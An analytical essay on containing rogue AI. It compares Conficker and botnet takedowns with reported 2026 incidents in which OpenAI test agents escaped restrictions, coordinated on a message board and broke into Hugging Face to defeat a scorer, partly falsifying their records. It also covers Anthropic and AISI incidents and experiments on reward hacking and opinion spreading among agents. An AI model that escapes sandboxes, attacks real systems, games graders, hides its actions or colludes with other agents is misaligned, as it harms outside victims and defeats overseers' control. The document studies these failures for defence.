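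It is unclear how much credit the defenders deserve. The interviewees were judging their own work, and several believed that a determined author would have found another gap. The Rendon Group also thought that the worm's author had not tried very hard, perhaps because the worm had drawn so much attention. The fake antivirus scheme did make money. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the software for $50 to $100, and that police arrested several members of the gang behind it in 2011.

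Conficker also could not make new plans, so most of the infected machines were nearly harmless once they stopped receiving orders. An AI might be able to decide for itself what to do next, and cutting off its orders would then achieve much less.

The group's members considered the cleanup their greatest failure. Asghari and colleagues studied infected machines' attempts to contact the worm's controllers between 2009 and 2014, and found that nearly a million machines still had the worm at the end of that period. After infections peaked, the number in the median country fell by 37 percent each year. At that rate, about one in six infected machines would still be infected four years later. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace or upgrade their computers.

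Mancur Olson's theory explains this failure better than it explains the volunteers. The worm ran quietly, so an infected computer's owner had little reason to remove it. An internet provider that helped a customer clean a machine paid for the work, but most of the benefit went to other internet users. Several countries set up national centers to warn infected users through their providers, but the researchers found no sign that machines in those countries recovered faster. The study could have missed a modest effect, because it included only a handful of such countries and Germany's center opened after much of the country's response to Conficker was over. Finland, which had run a similar system since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others' computers were soon reinfected.

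Conficker infections persisted long after the worm's creators lost interest in it. The security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*, though it may have counted some machines more than once. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes how investigators still find old worms in industrial plants. Some of the computers are too old for modern security software, and the plants can't safely run without them.

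### Takedowns by police

The Working Group could not legally delete the worm from other people's computers, even to help them. Police can sometimes get legal permission to do this. In August 2023, the FBI removed the Qakbot malware from victims' computers under a court order, according to *News & Insights*, the news page of Shadowserver, a nonprofit that also belonged to the Working Group.

Removing a program does not stop criminals from spreading it again. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a network that other criminals paid to deliver their malware. The police then used the servers to make infected machines delete Emotet's own program, but Emotet was back by November.

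Operation Endgame, a campaign led by European and American police, has tried to solve this with repeated raids. Fortune (2024) reports that in the first round, in May 2024, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains. A year later they dismantled the DanaBot network, and prosecutors charged 16 people. DanaBot has since resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Competitors have also replaced disrupted networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* quotes Shadowserver's finding that Rhadamanthys became one of the leading password-stealing programs after the 2025 raids disrupted the market. Police took down Rhadamanthys that November.

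Another password stealer, StealC, was among the targets in June 2026, when authorities neutralized 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). The raid did not eliminate StealC, and police announced another action against it on November 12, less than five months later. Its operators may have rebuilt it, or the police may have been seizing what they missed the first time.

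These raids probably do some good, because criminals who are rebuilding have less time to steal, and victims who learn that their passwords are for sale can change them. But the police count the servers they seize, which is much easier than measuring how much crime they prevent. The Working Group could not arrest anyone or seize anything, yet it permanently shut Conficker's authors out of most of their network by blocking the worm's addresses every day for years. It was also lucky that the authors stopped looking for new ways in.

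## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

Unlike the Conficker worm, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 made their own plans, shared them with one another and changed them when they failed. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI kept records of what the agents did and had every right to stop them, but it didn't realize its agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

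Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents were trying to do.

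### Ten weeks of warning signs

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the incident began on May 8, while the company was training an experimental model. One agent had a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files from the internet, which the agent was not allowed to access. The agent tried to get around the restriction and failed, but it left a file on an internal service that many agents shared. On May 12 another agent that was missing a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the note and began using the service as a message board. The incident may have begun earlier, since OpenAI's list of events includes a file that agents wrote to the same service on April 20.

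By May 26, agents had reached the internet. At about the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw one agent using the message board and others online without permission. First detection therefore took only about 18 days, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the shared service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. They also saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

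Part of the explanation is probably that people expect a hacking test to set off hacking alerts. But pausing the test for a false alarm would have caused little delay. If pausing would lose one day of research, and ignoring a real break-in would lose 30, then pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real break-in is more than about 1 in 30. The responders already knew, 14 days before the Hugging Face attack began, that agents were somewhere they should not have been.

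Late on July 4 the agents overloaded the shared service and it stopped working. While restoring it, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control. The agents had done so nine days earlier. Within about a day, responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by another route. By comparison, the criminals behind Emotet took about ten months to return.

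OpenAI seems to have fixed a piece of software without asking why its agents kept attacking it. The model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face had been in training while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found afterward that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that agents got around them more often as training went on.

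### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found one another on a new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible to solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours of meeting, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

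The two companies first concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. If so, the attack was unnecessary, because the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

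The agents organized themselves quickly. One handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's score but teach the group something. This is some evidence that AIs may unite more easily than people do, and it looks like an exception to Mancur Olson's theory about large groups. However, recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or expected to fail anyway, so the sacrifice was often small. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes got into conflicts. More than 90 percent of those already established on the board joined the attack, though controlled experiments are a better guide to how misconduct spreads among agents.

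### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents first extracted private data from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday, July 11. Within 26 minutes they had posted some of the company's credentials on the message board. That afternoon they began running their own commands on its servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator control of several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, about 58 hours after the break-in began.

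Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions cover roughly four and a half days from July 9, because they include the agents' preparations elsewhere. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds over the whole period and one every 11 seconds on July 11, according to the daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

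Hugging Face credits its own AI with discovering the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. The discovery was a success, but it came late. According to noze, several systems raised alerts during the attack, but these were rated too low and the company did not connect them in time. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

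### Why it investigated with an open-weight model

Hugging Face needed to analyze thousands of commands, many of them disguised, to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the company also did not have to send the stolen credentials in the records to an outside provider.

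Steven Byrnes had predicted this kind of handicap in his reply to LeCun, arguing that caution would make the good side's AIs less useful in a fight. Here the victim's AI tools refused to help, while the attacking agents ran with many of their safeguards switched off. The handicap was fairly small in this case. It seems to have delayed the investigation more than it delayed the decision to cut the agents off, and a good substitute was available. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack, but it did not argue against safeguards. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders access to its models' hacking skills.

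### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. It said an autonomous AI system was responsible but that it did not know which model had powered the system. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, although they had taken over one of its services less than two weeks earlier.

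An alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 exposed the agents. It was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, which was enough time for about 900 actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

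On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its evidence included the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned what its agents had done by sending Hugging Face what it thought was a warning. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

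In its announcement, OpenAI stressed that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the Reuters reporting in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to realize what had happened. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not list them. Both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI's own alert exposed the agents but only Hugging Face's evidence showed whom they had attacked.

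Neither company has explained why this took four days from the first announcement. Most likely, each thought it was dealing with a separate incident. Hugging Face's announcement did not name the accounts or servers involved, so OpenAI had nothing to compare with its own records. Publishing those names might have led to an earlier match, though it could also have revealed to an attacker what the investigators knew. OpenAI asked as a possible victim, so the answer was unlikely to include the server name. The four days also included a weekend.

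The situation resembles June 2001, when the CIA and the FBI each knew part of the story about a future hijacker. But no rule seems to have stopped OpenAI and Hugging Face from sharing information, and they made the connection the day they compared credentials. The delay did not hurt Hugging Face, which had already cut the agents off, but it may have hurt OpenAI. A match on July 17 could have led OpenAI to stop the tests before the agents broke into its own systems on July 19.

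### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's admission led other developers to check their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified all of them by July 24, a day after it started looking. The two organizations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

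Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out. Claude usually assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which seems fair for most of the runs. But in four runs an older model recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. The newest model stopped when it realized this, though only after it had broken in.

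Anthropic has since built an automated monitor that watches its tests in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident just after OpenAI's admission. On July 28, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering the cause. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity had begun on July 25, and none of the attempts succeeded, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. Scientific American's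 *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safety filters, but had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test in real time.

Agents misbehaved in about 8 percent of the institute's runs and about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed, but the two rates are not comparable. The institute included failed attempts in a test with open internet access, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a wide variety of tests, most of which Claude probably had no way to break out of.

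The detection lags are easier to compare:

| Activity | Began | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents evade restrictions | May 8 | OpenAI team sees similar activity, about May 26 | About 18 days |
| OpenAI agents evade restrictions | May 8 | On-call staff investigate an alert, June 27 | 50 days |
| OpenAI agents evade restrictions | May 8 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, July 19 | 72 days |
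| OpenAI agents control shared service | June 26 | Responders find the takeover, July 5 | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face cuts them off, July 13 | About 2.5 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI makes the connection, July 20 | 9 days |
| Claude enters real systems | April | Anthropic finds the incidents, by July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders | July 25 | AISI detects the transfers, July 28 | About 3 days |

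A team had seen the behavior about 18 days into OpenAI's 72 days, but another 54 days passed before anyone stopped the tests for good. The 72 days span several training and testing runs, so they measure how long a pattern of behavior continued rather than how long a single plot stayed hidden.

Some of these lags are shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median for 2025, and all are shorter than the average for spies using Brickstorm. But the agents made little effort to hide from people. Like Mandiant's figures, the table omits incidents nobody has found. Without OpenAI's admission, Anthropic's incidents might still be missing from it.

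### An ordinary security failure

On one reading, the Hugging Face incident was a familiar kind of break-in, carried out by AI agents instead of people. noze blames three ordinary configuration mistakes for turning a limited intrusion into a serious one. The security firm Elastic calls the attack path familiar and says its products already watch for such behavior, though it has an interest in saying so. The agents also relied heavily on credentials that people had carelessly left on the public internet. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that got loose in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. He asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the computer crime law used against the student.

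Several facts support this reading. OpenAI had removed many of the safeguards it uses in products to measure the models' full abilities. In its later experiments, restoring the instructions and software from its products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems they should have left alone. The agents were pursuing high test scores, not power. They did limited damage. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to concern the tests, though they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts.

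If the failure was ordinary, better monitoring should help a great deal. OpenAI has calculated that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Detection is easier in hindsight, however, when the designers know what to look for. The alert of June 27 had achieved nothing, so OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response that took an hour would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing Hugging Face's credentials, which took 26 minutes, but probably fast enough to stop them from gaining administrator control.

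### A warning of worse

The incident can also be read as more worrying because the agents' goal was harmless. They took control of other people's computers to try to get a better score, not to gain power. An agent with a worse goal could use the same access to do much more harm. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and expects criminals to build such groups deliberately.

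These agents were also unusually easy to catch. They wrote down their plans in plain language, crashed a service that their supervisors relied on and posted tens of thousands of messages on a message board. When they tried to hide something, they were trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI still did not act on many of the clues it had, and a rogue AI that wanted to deceive its overseers would presumably leave fewer.

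The agents may also have weakened the evidence by trying to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues examined the records of roughly 1,300 agents and found that about 7 percent of the agents had falsified some entries, apparently only in small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts at concealment it observed had affected the records its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding, since OpenAI supplied the records in which they found the false entries.

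The outside investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out the first incidents in May and the attack on OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information, though the researchers said the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted. The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI models that they described as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm, the question that matters most for choosing between the two readings. Forlini (2026) also points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

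It is unclear how much credit the defenders deserve for stopping the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators the researchers identified, stopped running around the start of July 12, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access. The researchers could not find out why.

Both readings seem largely right, because they answer different questions. Ordinary mistakes explain how the agents got in, and better security would have stopped many of them. But the incident was an unusually easy test of containment. OpenAI could read the agents' plans and had the authority to shut them down, and it still needed 72 days. The agents' recklessness was fortunate, because their failure taught OpenAI and other developers a lesson with fairly little harm. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. A developer can do this only while it controls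 the computers its agents run on, and on July 19 agents had gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's computers.

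## Experiments with a few misbehaving agents in a larger group

Anyone who expects 99 aligned AIs to contain one rogue is assuming that the 99 can agree on what to do and that they will stay aligned. Both assumptions could fail if the rogue belongs to the group, because the others read its messages and may believe or copy it. Computer scientists have studied the agreement problem since about 1980. More recently, researchers have tested both assumptions on groups of language models.

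### How many traitors a group can tolerate

The standard theory comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which describes unreliable computers as generals camped around a city. The generals communicate by messenger and do not know which of them are traitors. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he gave.

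Three generals cannot guarantee this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did order the second lieutenant to retreat, the second lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

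A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If a loyal commander orders an attack and one lieutenant lies about it, each loyal lieutenant still counts two orders out of three to attack. If the commander is the traitor and tells two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat, all three lieutenants count two orders to attack and one to retreat, so they all attack.

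More generally, a group of n can tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. If 30 generals could tolerate 10 traitors, three generals could each play the parts of ten of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. An earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), gives the rigorous proof. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a faulty one.

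A group of 100 can therefore tolerate 33 traitors, far more than the one that a 99 percent majority would face. Signatures that nobody can forge raise the limit further. If a commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can expose him by comparing them, so three generals are enough to cope with one traitor. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are, though it may be a bad order if the commander is a traitor.

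This protection requires extra coordination. Without signatures, the original method needs up to 9,702 messages to protect a group of 100 against one traitor, and about 90 million to protect it against three. Later methods need far fewer messages, but a group that wants a guarantee against f traitors may still have to wait while f members relay an order one after another.

The theory also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, which language models often fail to do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Even without traitors, only 42 percent of the groups reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds, and larger groups did worse. Even fewer groups succeeded when the researchers added one to four traitors to eight honest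 agents. These groups usually failed by running out of time rather than by agreeing on a bad number, but a delay could be enough to help a rogue that is about to attack.

Both models were small, and the larger succeeded about four times as often as the smaller, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. When the instructions mentioned that traitors might be present, the larger model's success rate fell from 75 to 59 percent, even though there were none. Real groups would have good reason to be suspicious, because reliable agents cannot tell a colleague's honest mistake from sabotage, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out.

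### How an accepted cheat spreads

The theory treats the number of traitors as fixed, but it may grow in a network of AI agents because one compromised agent can compromise others, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board to tell one another how to cheat, but according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. By controlling which agents see an example of cheating, an experiment can test whether cheating spreads between agents or whether they were already inclined to cheat.

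Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. He preregistered them, meaning he fixed the design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

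Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Only 4 percent of agents cheated when the record held only honest work, but 94 percent did when it showed a cheat that had been accepted. At that rate, one accepted cheat in a team of 16 would lead about 14 of the other 15 agents to cheat in the next round. The cheaters gained imitators just by getting their work accepted, whereas Cortés had to fight and bargain for his allies.

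Agents seem to have cheated partly because they took acceptance as permission. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the tests would be accepted. Without that sentence and with an empty record, only 4 of 68 cheated. But a teammate's cheat also showed agents a method that worked when every honest attempt failed, which may be why many copied cheats that had been condemned. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

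In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. However, 33 percent of agents in his first team experiment cheated in the opening round, before there was any cheat to see. This weakens his evidence, because it is unclear how much seeing the rejected cheats increased cheating.

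Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid's largest test used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and left all the code unlabeled. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems he used. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

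The study shows that an ordinary model that behaves well alone can misbehave in a group, but it is limited evidence about rogue AI. Every task was a programming problem with a broken test, so cheating hurt nobody, and an agent that cheats on such a test might still refuse to help seize power. Four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and the 94 percent figure comes from that model. When they could see one accepted cheat, another OpenAI model cheated 58 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the broken test in all 84 cases.

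### Committed minorities

Vaid's cheaters offered their teammates something useful, but other experiments test how large a minority must be to change a group's behavior by persistence alone. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and tried to type the same name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, a few people working for the researchers began to insist on a different one.

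Minorities of up to 21 percent failed to win over the group, and only about 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 to 31 percent won over most of the group every time. In one case, adding a single person to the minority was enough to change the outcome.

The tipping point is so sharp because each conversion makes the next one more likely, as with the surrenders in Afghanistan. In the researchers' model, people choose the name that would have worked best in their recent encounters. Suppose someone remembers their last 12 encounters and switches if more than half of those partners used the new name. This would happen by chance alone about one time in 20,000 if 10 percent of the group is committed to the new name, and about one time in 70 if 25 percent is.

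Centola and colleagues did not expect the 25 percent threshold to be universal, and it does not hold for language models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of 24 or 48 copies of one model. The share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent, or about one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which of two arbitrary letters the group had settled on. One model abandoned its less favored letter without outside pressure. These models are now old. The threshold also depends on how a group's members meet, according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026).

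An aligned majority would presumably care more about its values than about a letter. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested groups of 50 copies of a model on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly showed one agent what all the others thought and asked which side it supported. Let m be the share of the group on one side minus the share on the other. The chance P that an agent chose the first side closely followed

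P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference.

Small differences in h can decide whether a group recovers from manipulation. Suppose β is 2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses its preferred side 69 percent of the time if h is 0.2 and 77 percent if h is 0.3. If something pushes everyone to the other side, the group with h at 0.3 drifts back to its original view, but the group with h at 0.2 stays stuck with about 94 percent of its members on the side they don't prefer. According to the researchers' formula, about 20 committed agents could tip 50 agents with h at 0.2, and the change would last after the 20 had left.

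In some of the researchers' cases, hostile agents making up less than 10 percent of the group were enough to sway the majority. In others, the majority was very robust. In a case about renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the researchers surrounded 50 agents with 225 committed opponents, then removed the opponents, and the 50 returned to their original view. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also finds that interaction can override a model's preferences, and that the effect depends on group size.

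"Misalignment" here means only that a group departed from its model's usual preference, on topics that included cats versus dogs. The agents saw a list of opinions without arguments, and the researchers turned off or minimized the models' reasoning where they could. The finding that matters for small rogue groups is that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority looks bigger if it posts more. If 1 percent of a group posted 33 times as often as everyone else, it would write a quarter of the messages.

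### Agents that resisted

The best evidence that a majority can resist comes from *Mind Viruses* (2026), in which Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They put one agent with such an idea on a software team with five others. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily.

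A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Many ideas also lost their meaning as agents retold them. After several conversations, an argument for American dominance had become a note about the agents' dependence on Linux. Some ideas survived ten retellings mostly intact. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the threat to be real but currently limited.

Their warning worked much better than the one in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, which made agreement harder. The two results are compatible, because distrusting its colleagues makes an agent harder to mislead but also makes it harder for the group to agree. The warnings in Vaid's teams may have avoided this problem by naming a specific fault instead of casting doubt on everyone.

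A model's resistance to one kind of bad influence is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated, then showed their code to other models as examples. After ten examples from the source whose cheating spread more, GPT-5.5 cheated less than 1 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 85 percent. But in Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the Claude model did not. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither shows that one company's models are safer in general.

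Hu and colleagues also found that honest work generally diluted the cheating as agents passed code along a chain. But on hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating could persist or even grow after the original cheater had left. Agents that assigned work sometimes favored the cheaters, whose results looked better, so a majority can give a rogue minority more resources without adopting its methods.

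### When copies fail together

A minority can also grow without any contact between its members. In Vaid's experiment, the sentence about acceptance led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, although none had seen another agent's work. The agents were copies of one model reading the same words. If most of the world's AIs are copies of a few models, one flaw could make many of them misbehave at once.

Copies of one model, like the layers of Israel's border defenses, do not fail independently. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of having a flaw that makes it turn rogue in some situation. If all 100 agents in a group are copies of that model, there is a 1 percent chance that they would all turn rogue in that situation, leaving no majority to contain them.

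The obvious remedy is to use different models. With five models, 20 copies of each and independent flaws, the chance that more than a third of the agents turn rogue, enough to break the guarantee for unsigned messages, falls to about 1 in 1,000. The chance that most do falls to about 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one model fails rises from 1 percent to almost 5 percent. Using different models therefore reduces the danger if the remaining agents can contain 20 rogues, but increases it if 20 rogues can release a pandemic before anyone stops them.

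The flaws of different models are also unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. The three models that adopted the idea of AI dominance came from three different companies. Three others resisted it, though, so a mixed team would probably have kept some members that objected. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect mixed groups to be harder to infect, but the experiments on conventions, opinions and agreement all used identical copies, so they do not show how much mixing would help.

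Independent checks may help even when the models are the same. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was a copy of the model that had written many of them, so a model's readiness to cheat did not stop it from recognizing cheating when that was its job. Such a reviewer would be less useful against a flaw that also affected its judgment. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers reduced cheating but also rejected some genuine solutions. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. These tests do not depend on any model's judgment, but someone still has to write them correctly, and a single wrong answer in a test tempted his agents to cheat.

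## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which defenses they favor

Most of the small actors in the historical cases were people, and some of their outcomes depended on human limits, such as the time it takes to train a fighter. Other outcomes depended on factors that would matter just as much for software, such as how hard the actor was to find. Some differences between human rebels and rogue AIs are already visible in today's systems, while others are guesses about future systems.

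### How a rogue AI would differ from human rebels

The biggest difference between a rogue AI and a human insurgency is that software can be copied. The Tamil Tigers could not replace their losses, because a new fighter takes years to grow up and months to train. A new copy of an AI model has all the skills of the original as soon as it starts running. Companies already rely on this. OpenAI, for example, launched tens of thousands of agents for a single hacking test. The idea that a rogue could keep copies running beyond its developer's reach is still conjecture. The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all. To survive such a shutdown, a rogue would have to steal its own weights (the huge file of numbers that makes up the model) and find powerful computers to run them on.

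AI is also clearly faster than people at computer work. The OpenAI agents averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Whether AI would be faster at physical work is much less clear. Having an AI order the equipment does not make bacteria grow faster, and Aum's biological program failed in the laboratory.

Human rebels ignore the law too, so freedom from law, often listed as an advantage of rogue AI, is not new. A lack of fear may be a new advantage. Aum shelved its weapons programs several times because it expected a police raid. An AI that did not mind being caught would be harder to deter, although one that wanted to avoid being shut down might be as cautious as Aum was.

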